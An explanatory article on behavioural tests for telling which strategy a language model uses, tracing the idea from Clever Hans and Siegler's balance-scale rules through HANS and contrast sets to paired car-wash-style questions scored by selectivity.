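# Behavioural tests for finding out which strategy a language model uses on a task

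## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue whatever text it is given, including by answering questions. Researchers usually measure a model's ability by giving it a list of questions and counting the right answers, but this count doesn't show how the model reached them. To find out, experimenters use behavioural tests, in which they change the questions in a planned way and see which answers change. These tests don't require access to the system's inner workings, so psychologists could use them on animals and children long before language models existed.

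A strategy here is a procedure that maps problems to answers, and we identify it by the pattern of right and wrong answers it predicts. A shortcut is a strategy that relies on a feature correlated with the right answer in the usual questions, so it fails when the correlation breaks. General reasoning uses the features that determine the answer, so it works across the whole class of problems.

Suppose a teacher tends to make the correct option in a multiple-choice test longer than the wrong ones. A pupil who uses the shortcut of always ticking the longest option may well get the same mark as a classmate who knows the subject. On another teacher's test, where all the options are the same length, the classmate does about as well as before, but the first pupil has to guess. A score predicts performance on new problems only if the strategy that produced it also works on them.

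### Clever Hans

The classic case is a horse, Clever Hans, whose owner Wilhelm von Osten began to exhibit him in Germany in 1904. When asked "What is three times four?", Hans would tap his hoof twelve times (Center for Inquiry, 2013). The online course provider FutureLearn recounts that a commission including two zoologists, a psychologist and a circus manager examined him, found no trickery, and passed the case to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst. In one test described in *Clever Hans* (1907), Pfungst showed the horse cards with numerals on them. Hans gave the right number in 98% of 42 answers when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 such problems right, compared with 29 of 31 when both men knew the sum. Hans could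 not add and was instead watching the questioner, who unintentionally bent forward slightly after asking the question and jerked his head up a little when the taps reached the right number. In the sample series that Pfungst prints, every wrong answer is too high (14 taps for 8, 17 for 10), which is consistent with Hans tapping until he saw a signal to stop.

Pfungst established that the signal was visual by fitting the horse with large blinders. Hans gave the right answer in 6% of 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of 56 trials in which he could. The blinders upset Hans, who raved and tore at his lines, but he wore them in both sets of trials, so his distress cannot account for the difference. The trials in which he could see the questioner served as a control condition, a comparison that shares the incidental features of an intervention but not the feature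 under test. (For a language model, the comparison is between prompts, the texts that the model receives.) Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* attributes the 6% to von Osten's not knowing the answer, which confuses the blinder trials with a separate experiment in which the answer was kept from the questioner. That experiment showed that Hans depended on the questioner, while the blinder trials showed that he needed to see him.

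An earlier round with smaller blinders shows how easily an intervention that only partly works can mislead. Hans could sometimes see over the edge, so Pfungst had to class 39 of 108 trials as undecided. Von Osten counted these as trials in which the horse could not see. This made just over half of the "blind" answers correct, and Hans seemed not to need his eyes.

### Siegler's balance scale

The tests of Hans had to distinguish one shortcut from one kind of competence. Children's errors are more varied, and in 1976 the developmental psychologist Robert Siegler published a method for telling several candidate strategies apart at once. He used a balance scale, a beam with pegs at equal intervals on either side of a fulcrum. The experimenter puts a pile of equally heavy weights on one peg on each side while a pin holds the beam still. The child predicts whether the left side will go down, the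 right side will, or the beam will balance. The outcome depends on the torque on each side, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the fulcrum.

Siegler first interviewed children about how they solved such problems, as Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, recount, and then proposed four rules:

- Rule I: compare the numbers of weights and ignore distance.
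- Rule II: compare the numbers of weights, and look at distance only if they are equal.
- Rule III: consider both weight and distance, and guess when they point in opposite directions.
- Rule IV: calculate the two torques and compare them.

He also sorted the problems into six types, and the rules differ in which types they get right. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) lists the percentage of correct answers expected from each rule on each type, where 33% means a guess among three responses. The bottom row of the table below adds up those percentages for Siegler's test of 24 problems, four of each type.

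| Problem type | Layout | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | equal weights, equal distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | unequal weights, equal distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | equal weights, unequal distances | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | cues conflict, side with more weights falls | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | cues conflict, side with greater distance falls | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
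| Conflict-balance | cues conflict, beam balances | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Expected score out of 24 | | 12 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Rule II and Rule III both earn 16 out of 24 on average, so the total cannot be used to predict how a child would do on a different mix of problems. A child using Rule II should get all 20 right on a set of 20 new conflict-weight problems and none right on a set of 20 conflict-distance problems. A child using Rule III should get nearly 7 right on either set. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* shows similar totals in actual test results. It sorts children into five groups by their patterns of answers, and two of the groups averaged 60.5% and 61.9% correct. The group with the highest average, 69.9%, used a mistaken procedure, adding weight to distance on each side and comparing the sums.

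Siegler scored each child's pattern of answers by counting departures from each rule, and credited the child with a rule if there were fewer than four (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991, *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*). About 90% of the children fitted one of the four rules. But few of the 24 problems separate neighbouring rules. Rules I and II give different answers only on the four distance problems. A child who answers two of these by Rule I, two by Rule II, and all the rest as both rules require departs from each rule twice.

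### Diagnostic items

This method depends on finding problems for which the rules give different answers. In one problem, a balance scale has 4 weights at distance 1 on the left and 2 weights at distance 3 on the right. A child who compares only weights answers that the left side falls, but the right side does, because the torques are 4 and 6. With the left-hand weights at distance 2 instead, the torques are 8 and 6, so comparing weights and comparing torques both give the correct answer, "left". A child who gives that answer could have used either strategy.

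Formally, let f and g be two strategies, and let f(x) and g(x) be the answers they give to a problem x. Then x is a diagnostic item for f and g if

f(x) ≠ g(x).

Whether an item is diagnostic depends on which two strategies are being compared. The problem with 4 weights at distance 1 and 2 weights at distance 3 separates Rule I from Rule IV, but it does not separate Rule I from Rule II, because both go by weight there. It also singles out children who add weight and distance, since 4 + 1 equals 2 + 3 and they should expect the beam to balance. A strategy that guesses on conflict problems, such as Rule III, has no single answer f(x) on them, so one compares the probabilities of the possible answers instead.

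One answer may be a slip, so experimenters collect several diagnostic items and weigh them together. Suppose that each item has two possible answers, one predicted by f and the other by g, and that anyone following either strategy departs from it 10% of the time. On ten items, eight answers go f's way and two go g's way. If the strategy is f, each of the eight had probability 0.9 and each of the two had probability 0.1; if it is g, the probabilities swap. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable these answers are under f than under g, comes to

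(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.1⁸ × 0.9²) = 9⁶ = 531,441.

Each answer in f's favour multiplies the ratio by 9 and each answer against it divides by 9. An item on which f and g agree multiplies it by 1, so a thousand of those would add nothing. (The ratio is not yet the odds that f is the true strategy, which also depend on how plausible f and g were beforehand.)

A ratio this large from only ten answers deserves some suspicion, and it depends on two assumptions. One is that the items are independent, meaning that, given the strategy, a slip on one item does not make a slip on another more likely. If the experimenter had really asked five questions, each twice in nearly the same words, and slips always came in pairs, there would be only five observations, four for f and one for g, and the ratio would fall to 9³, or 729.

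The true strategy must also be on the list of candidates. The ratio of half a million to one compares f only with g. The same ten answers favour f over flipping a coin on every item by only about 4.4 to 1. A third strategy that gave f's answer on 80% of such items would fit them about one and a half times as well as f does.

Siegler's four rules for the balance scale left out adding weight to distance, yet Jansen and colleagues note that later studies found this and similar compensation rules to be among the most common in children of 11 and over. Hofman and colleagues point out that adding gives the correct answer to some conflict problems but not others. If a test included only conflict problems that adding answers correctly, a child who adds would get the same perfect score as a child who uses Rule IV.

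There is a statistical remedy, or at least a partial one. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) objects that Siegler's criterion for assigning a child to a rule is arbitrary, and recommends latent class analysis, which estimates from the answers themselves how many groups of children there are and how each group tends to respond. In the version that Hofman and colleagues use, the probability of a whole set of answers r₁, r₂, … is

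P(r) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c) × …,

where the sum runs over the classes c, and P(c) is the share of children in class c. An unforeseen rule can now turn up as a class of its own. The assumption of independence remains, since multiplying the separate probabilities is legitimate only if the answers are independent within a class. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, raise a further objection: the method presumes that children fall into a finite set of discrete classes, and its results can change with the constraints that the analyst imposes.

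### Behaviour and internal computation

A child's answers could fit Siegler's Rule I perfectly even if the child were not following that rule. Thomas (2009) notes that critics of Siegler have asked both whether his rules are enough to capture children's behaviour and whether rules play any causal part in producing it. These questions are separate because quite different mechanisms can compute the same answers from the same problems.

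McClelland and Jenkins built a small neural network, made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It had 20 input units for the weights and distances, four intermediate units and two output units. They trained it on balance problems, adjusting each connection to reduce the error in the output. Problems with equal distances appeared five or ten times as often as other problems, because they assumed that children have more experience of differences in weight. After each round of 100 problems, they tested it on 24 items modelled on Siegler's test. After an initial period, its answers met Siegler's criteria for one of the four rules on 85% of the tests, and it generally moved from simpler to more complex rules, as children do. Nobody had programmed any of the rules into the network, and it did not carry out their step-by-step comparisons.

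Inspecting the connections also showed that, in one run, the part of the network that handled distance began to develop some organisation between the 20th and 40th rounds of training, while the answers followed Rule I throughout. A behavioural test would have correctly assigned the same strategy at both points, but it would not have detected this internal change.

If the only evidence is behavioural, saying that a child or a language model uses Rule I means only that its answers depend on weight and distance in the way Rule I specifies. The claim that it stores the rule, or compares the weights before anything else, is about internal computation and needs other evidence. For a network, this can come from its connections or the activity of its units. For children, response times have helped. Jansen and colleagues report that children whose answers fitted Rule II spent unexpectedly long on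 conflict problems, where following the rule would mean stopping at the weights. These children evidently made more use of distance than could be seen from their answers.

A finer behavioural test compares problems of the same type. If a child follows one of Siegler's rules, these problems should all be equally hard. If the child blends weight and distance by degrees, a bigger gap between the torques should make a correct answer more likely. Ferretti and Butterfield found this kind of effect in the 1980s. Defenders of the rules replied that it appears only when the gap is extreme, while Schapiro and McClelland read the same data as showing a trend at every level. Hofman and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to two sets of data. For 779 children who took a paper-and-pencil test, the rule-based model did best. For 808 who played an online version with a time limit, feedback and rewards,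 the best model was a hybrid in which the size of the gap also mattered. The test conditions may have changed the children's strategies, but the online group also contained fewer older children, so the comparison does not settle whether the conditions caused the difference.

An experimenter can freely rewrite the problem given to a language model. A behavioural intervention is a deliberate change to the model's input, made to see how its output changes. The main kinds are the minimal pair, the distractor and the reframing. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ by one small edit, usually one that changes the correct answer, such as moving the left-hand pile of 4 weights from distance 2 to distance 1. A distractor is added text that doesn't change the correct answer but would mislead a model that uses a particular shortcut. For example, mentioning spare weights on the table would mislead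 a model that counts every weight in the text. A reframing gives the same problem a different story, wording, notation or form of question. For example, the beam might become a seesaw and the weights children of equal size.

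## Sentence pairs on which a word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer

An early use of diagnostic items on language models was in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis, and must label the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me".

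Researchers took most of their examples from two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). For both collections, online workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. By 2018, a model trained on SNLI correctly labelled over 86% of the pairs held out for testing.

### Answering from half the question

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, even though judging whether a premise implies a hypothesis requires reading both. The classifier gave the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses often wrote a contradiction by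 adding a word like "nobody" or "never", and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose, as in "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

A classifier like this is a partial-input baseline. Its score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether a model that sees both sentences uses it. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied on the shortcut, though some hard pairs may be difficult for any reader. But 72.7% is far above chance, so the model must also have used the premise.

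*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models write the hypotheses, so the clues don't come only from hurried human workers.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) removed the clues from a task they used to test BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first learned from a large body of text, partly by filling in missing words. Researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on examples of a particular task. Each item in Niven and Kao's task gives a claim and a reason, and the model must pick which of two statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other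 search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. But when Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the connecting statements alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%. One clue was the word "not". In 64% of items, only one of the two statements contained it, and that statement was correct 61% of the time.

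Niven and Kao then added a second version of every item with the claim negated, so that the other statement became correct. Any strategy that ignores the claim gives the same answer to both versions and gets exactly one right. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the new set and never exceeded 53%.

### The HANS test set

A partial-input baseline can't detect a shortcut that compares the two sentences. A few months before Niven and Kao, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had published a test for three shortcuts of this sort. They called it HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, where NLI is natural language inference. Each shortcut gives the label "entailment" under a different condition:

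| Shortcut | Condition for "entailment" | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The artist and the student called the judge → The student called the judge | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
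| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

These conditions are nested, because a grammatical unit of the premise is also an unbroken stretch of it, and every word in that stretch is in the premise. A model that uses lexical overlap will therefore fail on all three kinds of pair.

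McCoy and colleagues had reason to suspect these shortcuts in particular, because lexical overlap usually gives the right answer in MNLI's training set. They counted 2,158 pairs on which it is right and 261 on which it is wrong, so it is right about 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (for example, the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care"). A model could learn to handle these pairs separately and keep the shortcut for everything else.

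HANS contains 30,000 pairs, 10,000 for each shortcut. A computer generated them from 30 templates, half of which produce pairs that the shortcut gets right. The words mostly name people and things that any of them might do, because a model could otherwise reject an implausible sentence such as "The book read the student" without comparing it with the premise.

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On the HANS pairs for which "entailment" is correct, it scored 95% (lexical overlap), 99% (subsequence) and 98% (constituent). On the pairs for which "entailment" is wrong, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. A model that guessed would get about half right in each of the six parts, so BERT's 55% average doesn't mean it was guessing. Its answers were close to those the shortcuts would give, though it didn't follow them strictly. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object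 trade places, but about half right when the hypothesis repeats a clause that follows "if" or "unless".

To check whether the sentences are just confusing, McCoy and colleagues gave some of the pairs to 95 online workers, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists, who averaged 97%. The workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% when "entailment" was correct and 77% when it was not, so the shortcuts can't explain their errors.

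The result has two limits. First, every pair in HANS has complete overlap, so a model that labelled any two short sentences in this style "entailment" would produce the same scores. Pairs in the same style without the overlap would have been a control for this. Second, the strict form of the lexical overlap shortcut applies to only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%, so BERT must have reached nearly all of its 84% accuracy on MNLI in some other way. It may have used a looser version, in which more overlap makes "entailment" more likely, but HANS doesn't test for that.

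### Fine-tuning BERT 100 times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, using the same pretrained model and the same examples each time. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of the final layer, which outputs the label. On 9,815 MNLI pairs not used in training, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

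The runs scored between 5% and 55% on the HANS pairs that the lexical overlap shortcut gets wrong. When the subject and object were swapped, the worst run got none right and the best got 66%. The other two shortcuts were harder to avoid, with no run scoring above 14% on the pairs that the subsequence shortcut gets wrong or above 24% on those that the constituent shortcut gets wrong.

This is strong evidence that a standard score doesn't determine which strategy a model uses, because the 100 models had the same design, the same training examples and almost the same score, yet answered the diagnostic items very differently. If pairs that contradict lexical overlap are as rare in the 9,815 test pairs as in the training set, the test set contains only six or seven of them. A model that got them all wrong would score less than 0.1 percentage points below one that got them all right, while the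 100 models' scores varied by 1.2 points.

The models' parameters also provide some evidence that the runs differ in kind. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that did well on the overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. These basins are regions of low-error parameter settings separated by settings with higher error.

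### Was the training data to blame?

BERT's failure on HANS may reflect its training examples, which hardly ever contradicted the shortcut, rather than an inability to learn when the shortcut fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen largely agree, and they point to other tests in which BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. When they retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs generated in the same way as HANS, it scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. After the same training, an older model still got only 26% right on the pairs where lexical overlap fails, because its design ignores word order.

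BERT might have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues retrained it with six of the 30 kinds of pair left out and tested it on those, repeating this until they had left out each kind once. When they left out the pairs in which subject and object trade places, BERT's accuracy on them still rose from 0% to 100%. BERT did much worse on passive sentences, getting 0% of the non-entailed ones right when the added data contained only entailed ones. When the added data contained only non-entailed passives, it got 0% of the entailed ones right, although it had scored 100% on these before the retraining. It had apparently learned to judge entailment by the passive form itself, which is another shortcut.

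So the objection seems right about the cause of the failure, but it doesn't change what the original BERT did with overlapping sentences. It would also be risky to assume that a model has a general strategy just because extra examples have fixed its score.

Milder changes to training have had smaller effects. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) added MNLI sentences to the training data with the subject and object exchanged or the verb in the passive. This raised BERT's overall HANS score from 57% to 65%, according to *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). The 2025 paper also notes that fine-tuning for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, improves HANS scores significantly.

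### Later models

Models fine-tuned on MNLI still tend to get these pairs wrong. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinarily fine-tuned BERT scored 9.5% on the pairs that lexical overlap gets wrong, and 54.3% after training designed to counter shortcuts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), models from the newer LLaMA and Qwen families, fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI, got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. Adding general guidance about the task raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, which is still no better than guessing.

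Most people now use language models by describing the task in a prompt, without fine-tuning. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several models this way on 3,000 HANS pairs for each shortcut. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them, and for the original BERT for comparison. In each cell, the first score is for pairs on which "entailment" is correct, and the second is for pairs on which it is wrong.

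| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99 / 42 | 99.7 / 6 | 96 / 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 |
| GPT-4 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 73.5 | 97 / 80 |

GPT-4 did much better than BERT, but most of its errors were still on pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Mistral-7B's high scores after the slash are less impressive because it also rejected about half of the hypotheses that do follow.

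The same caution applies to asking the model for a chain of thought (the intermediate steps it writes before its answer), which Yuan and colleagues recommend as a remedy. With it, LLaMA2-Chat-13B's score rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on the pairs that the constituent shortcut gets wrong, but fell from 95.9% to 53.9% on the pairs that the shortcut gets right, so the average of the two hardly changed. The model answered "entailment" less often but was no better at identifying when that label was correct. GPT-4 did improve on the constituent pairs, to 96% and 94%, but it got worse on the subsequence pairs whose correct answer is "non-entailment".

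Min and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 82% overall on HANS and 91% on MNLI. GPT-4o is several generations old as of October 2026, so we can't infer from these scores how the strongest current models would do. HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on its sentences. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, searched the training text of two models they had built and found little or no trace of HANS, but other developers' training text may differ.

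### Contrast sets

Writing HANS required guessing the shortcuts first. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more general method that relies less on such guesses. Someone who knows the task well edits an item from an existing test to make new versions, each of which forms a minimal pair with the original. In one example, the question is which of two events came first, and changing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked" reverses the order. The edit leaves most of the wording unchanged, including any accidental clues, so a strategy that relies on those clues will give the same answer as before.

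The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In the formal definition, a contrast set for an item x is a sample of items x′ with

d(x, x′) < ε,

where d measures how different two items are and ε is a small number. In practice, the person writing the edits judges what counts as small. A model is consistent on the set only if it answers every item in it correctly.

Consistency can distinguish two strategies that have the same accuracy. Suppose a set has two items, and the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A strategy that ignores the edited words gets exactly one of them right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. Flipping a coin also gives 50% accuracy on average, but its expected consistency is 25%, because it gets both items right a quarter of the time.

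Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing tests, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original items. For many of the tests, producing 1,000 items took about a week of one person's work. They advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because this would bias the items towards that model's weaknesses.

They also point out that contrast sets can show that a model departs from the correct pattern of answers but can't confirm that it follows the pattern, because nobody can write every possible edit. If McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had left out only the pairs that swap subject and object, the retrained BERT would have scored 100%, and they would not have found its new shortcut for passives.

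## Editing one fact: the car wash question and its paired version

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) recommended walking, according to Jo (2026) in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

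In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that the software company Opper put the question to 53 models. On the first try, 11 of them answered "drive". In ten further runs, five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. The wrong answers usually cited the short distance. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive.

### Why "drive" is ambiguous evidence

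If a model recommends walking, its answer clearly doesn't depend enough on where the car has to be. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because it may not depend on that either. Two of the 11 models that were right the first time, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten further runs, Sonar made the same argument but concluded "walk".

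*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question 20 times with a long prompt like those used in commercial products. It recommended driving in six answers, but only two of them mentioned that the car must be at the car wash.

A model might also answer "drive" because it generally prefers the cautious option. Driving gets a person to the car wash whatever the errand, so a model with this habit would be right without considering the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that one can detect the habit only by removing the constraint and asking again. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car, and should walk. The two questions together allow four patterns of answers:

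| Going to wash the car | Going to buy a gift card | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| drive | walk | take the car only if the errand requires it |
| drive | drive | always take the car |
| walk | walk | go by distance |
| walk | drive | none that makes sense |

Each question is a diagnostic item for only one of the two shortcuts, so it takes both to rule them out.

Tests of this kind of reasoning often include only questions to which the constraint applies. In one such test, Tang's *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint. This is good evidence that models often miss the constraint, but it does not show how many of their correct answers depended on it.

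### Selectivity

Li and colleagues call the option that the constraint requires the constraint-heavy action, C, and the option that the obvious cue favours the heuristic action, H. In the car wash question, C is driving and H is walking. The Active version of a question includes the constraint and the Removed version doesn't, so C is correct in Active and H is correct in Removed. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so they collect several answers and estimate two probabilities:

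p_A = P(C | Active) and p_R = P(C | Removed).

Here p_A is the accuracy that a test made up only of Active questions would report. Selectivity is the difference between the two:

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always answers both versions correctly has S = 1. A model whose answers ignore the edit has S = 0, whether it always drives, always walks or flips a coin. (Unlike consistency on a contrast set, S gives no credit for coin-flipping.) To put S on the same scale as accuracy, Li and colleagues average the accuracy on the two versions and call the result selective balanced accuracy:

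SBA = ½(p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S)/2.

They also name the two possible errors. Over-activation, OA = p_R, is choosing C when the constraint is absent. Under-activation, UA = 1 − p_A, is missing the constraint when it applies, as the four assistants did. Subtracting SBA from p_A gives

p_A − SBA = ½p_A − ½(1 − p_R) = ½(p_R − (1 − p_A)) = ½(OA − UA).

Accuracy on Active questions is therefore higher than the balanced score whenever a model over-activates more often than it under-activates.

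Claude Opus 4.6, for example, chose C in 100% of its answers to Active questions in Li and colleagues' main test, and in 18% of its answers to Removed ones. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. The balanced score is 0.09 lower than its score on Active questions alone, which is half the difference between its error rates on Removed questions (0.18) and Active ones (0). A model that always chose C would also get a perfect score on Active questions, but its balanced score would be only 0.5.

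### How Li and colleagues built the pairs

Their earlier test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts about everyday choices. In most of them a cue such as a short distance or a low price favours one option, and an unstated constraint rules it out. The constraints are of five kinds:

- Presence: an object must be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the means can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot.
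- Validity: a precondition fails, like driving on a flat tyre.
- Scope: the place doesn't offer the service, like tyre repair at a petrol station.
- Procedural: a step or time window is missed, like visiting a shop after it closes.

On the 142 main prompts with a constraint, 14 models averaged 84.2% accuracy. They averaged only 61.5% on presence constraints, compared with 82% to 93% on the other kinds. In 19 scenarios with strong, medium and weak versions of the cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened.

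HOB also has 141 prompts with the constraint removed, on which the models averaged 73.9%. This suggests that some models favour C by default, but the rewriting changed too much to be sure. For example, one original prompt is about washing a car before a road trip, while its rewrite is about picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. When Li and colleagues audited 100 of these pairs, only four met their criteria for a minimal pair, which require a length difference of at most two words and at least 80% similarity in characters.

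They then built CORE-100, which has 100 scenarios in four versions each. In one scenario, the versions are:

- Active: the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry.
- Removed: the object is a lamp, and nothing else changes.
- Explicit: the Active text, plus a clause that states the obstacle ("the couch is far too heavy to carry").
- SalienceControl: the Active text, plus an irrelevant clause of similar length and grammar ("the couch has a light gray fabric cover").

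SalienceControl is the control condition for Explicit, because it adds a clause too, but one that has nothing to do with the obstacle.

Li and colleagues drafted 141 candidate scenarios with help from Claude. Five trained volunteers rated each version of each scenario. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario within a round, so they couldn't spot the edit and guess its purpose. Two other volunteers compared the Active and Removed texts side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of its five raters agreed on the better action and the edit reversed that action. They also dropped scenarios whose constraint was open to dispute, including one that wrongly assumed household bleach can't chlorinate a swimming pool.

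They fixed the rules for inclusion before they tested any model. Before testing models on a batch of scenarios, they recorded the batch's hash, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word. These steps prevented them from choosing items by how models answered. By contrast, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, deliberately kept questions that a strong model had got wrong. The best of the 12 models they then tested avoided the trap in only 54.8% of 1,145 questions. As they acknowledge, this figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

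Li and colleagues also preregistered their analysis, recording in advance which comparisons they would make and with what code. They changed one threshold after seeing the ratings, lowering the required average naturalness from 4 out of 5 to 3 because the planned threshold would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria.

### Results for ten models

In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two labelled options. The bottom row gives the volunteers' ratings for comparison.

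| Model | p_A | p_R | S | SBA | p_A − SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.083 |
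| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.03 |

Every model over-activated more often than it under-activated, so accuracy on Active questions is higher than the balanced score for all ten models. The gaps remain statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first on Active questions to fourth on the balanced score, GPT-5.4 falls from seventh to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. The exact order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the selectivity of the top five models overlap.

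The models also make different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.6's most frequent answer was correct for both versions in 81 scenarios and C for both in the other 19, so it was never H when the constraint applied. Llama 4 Scout chose C for both versions in 39 scenarios and H for both in 19. Only one of the 1,000 combinations of model and scenario showed the reversed pattern, H with the constraint and C without it. Random answering would have produced that pattern much more often.

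Models missed presence constraints, the kind in the car wash question, much more often than other kinds. Across the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for the 16 presence scenarios and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-5.4 chose C in 47% of its answers to the Active presence questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose it. Over-activation rates varied less, from 19% to 28% across the five kinds.

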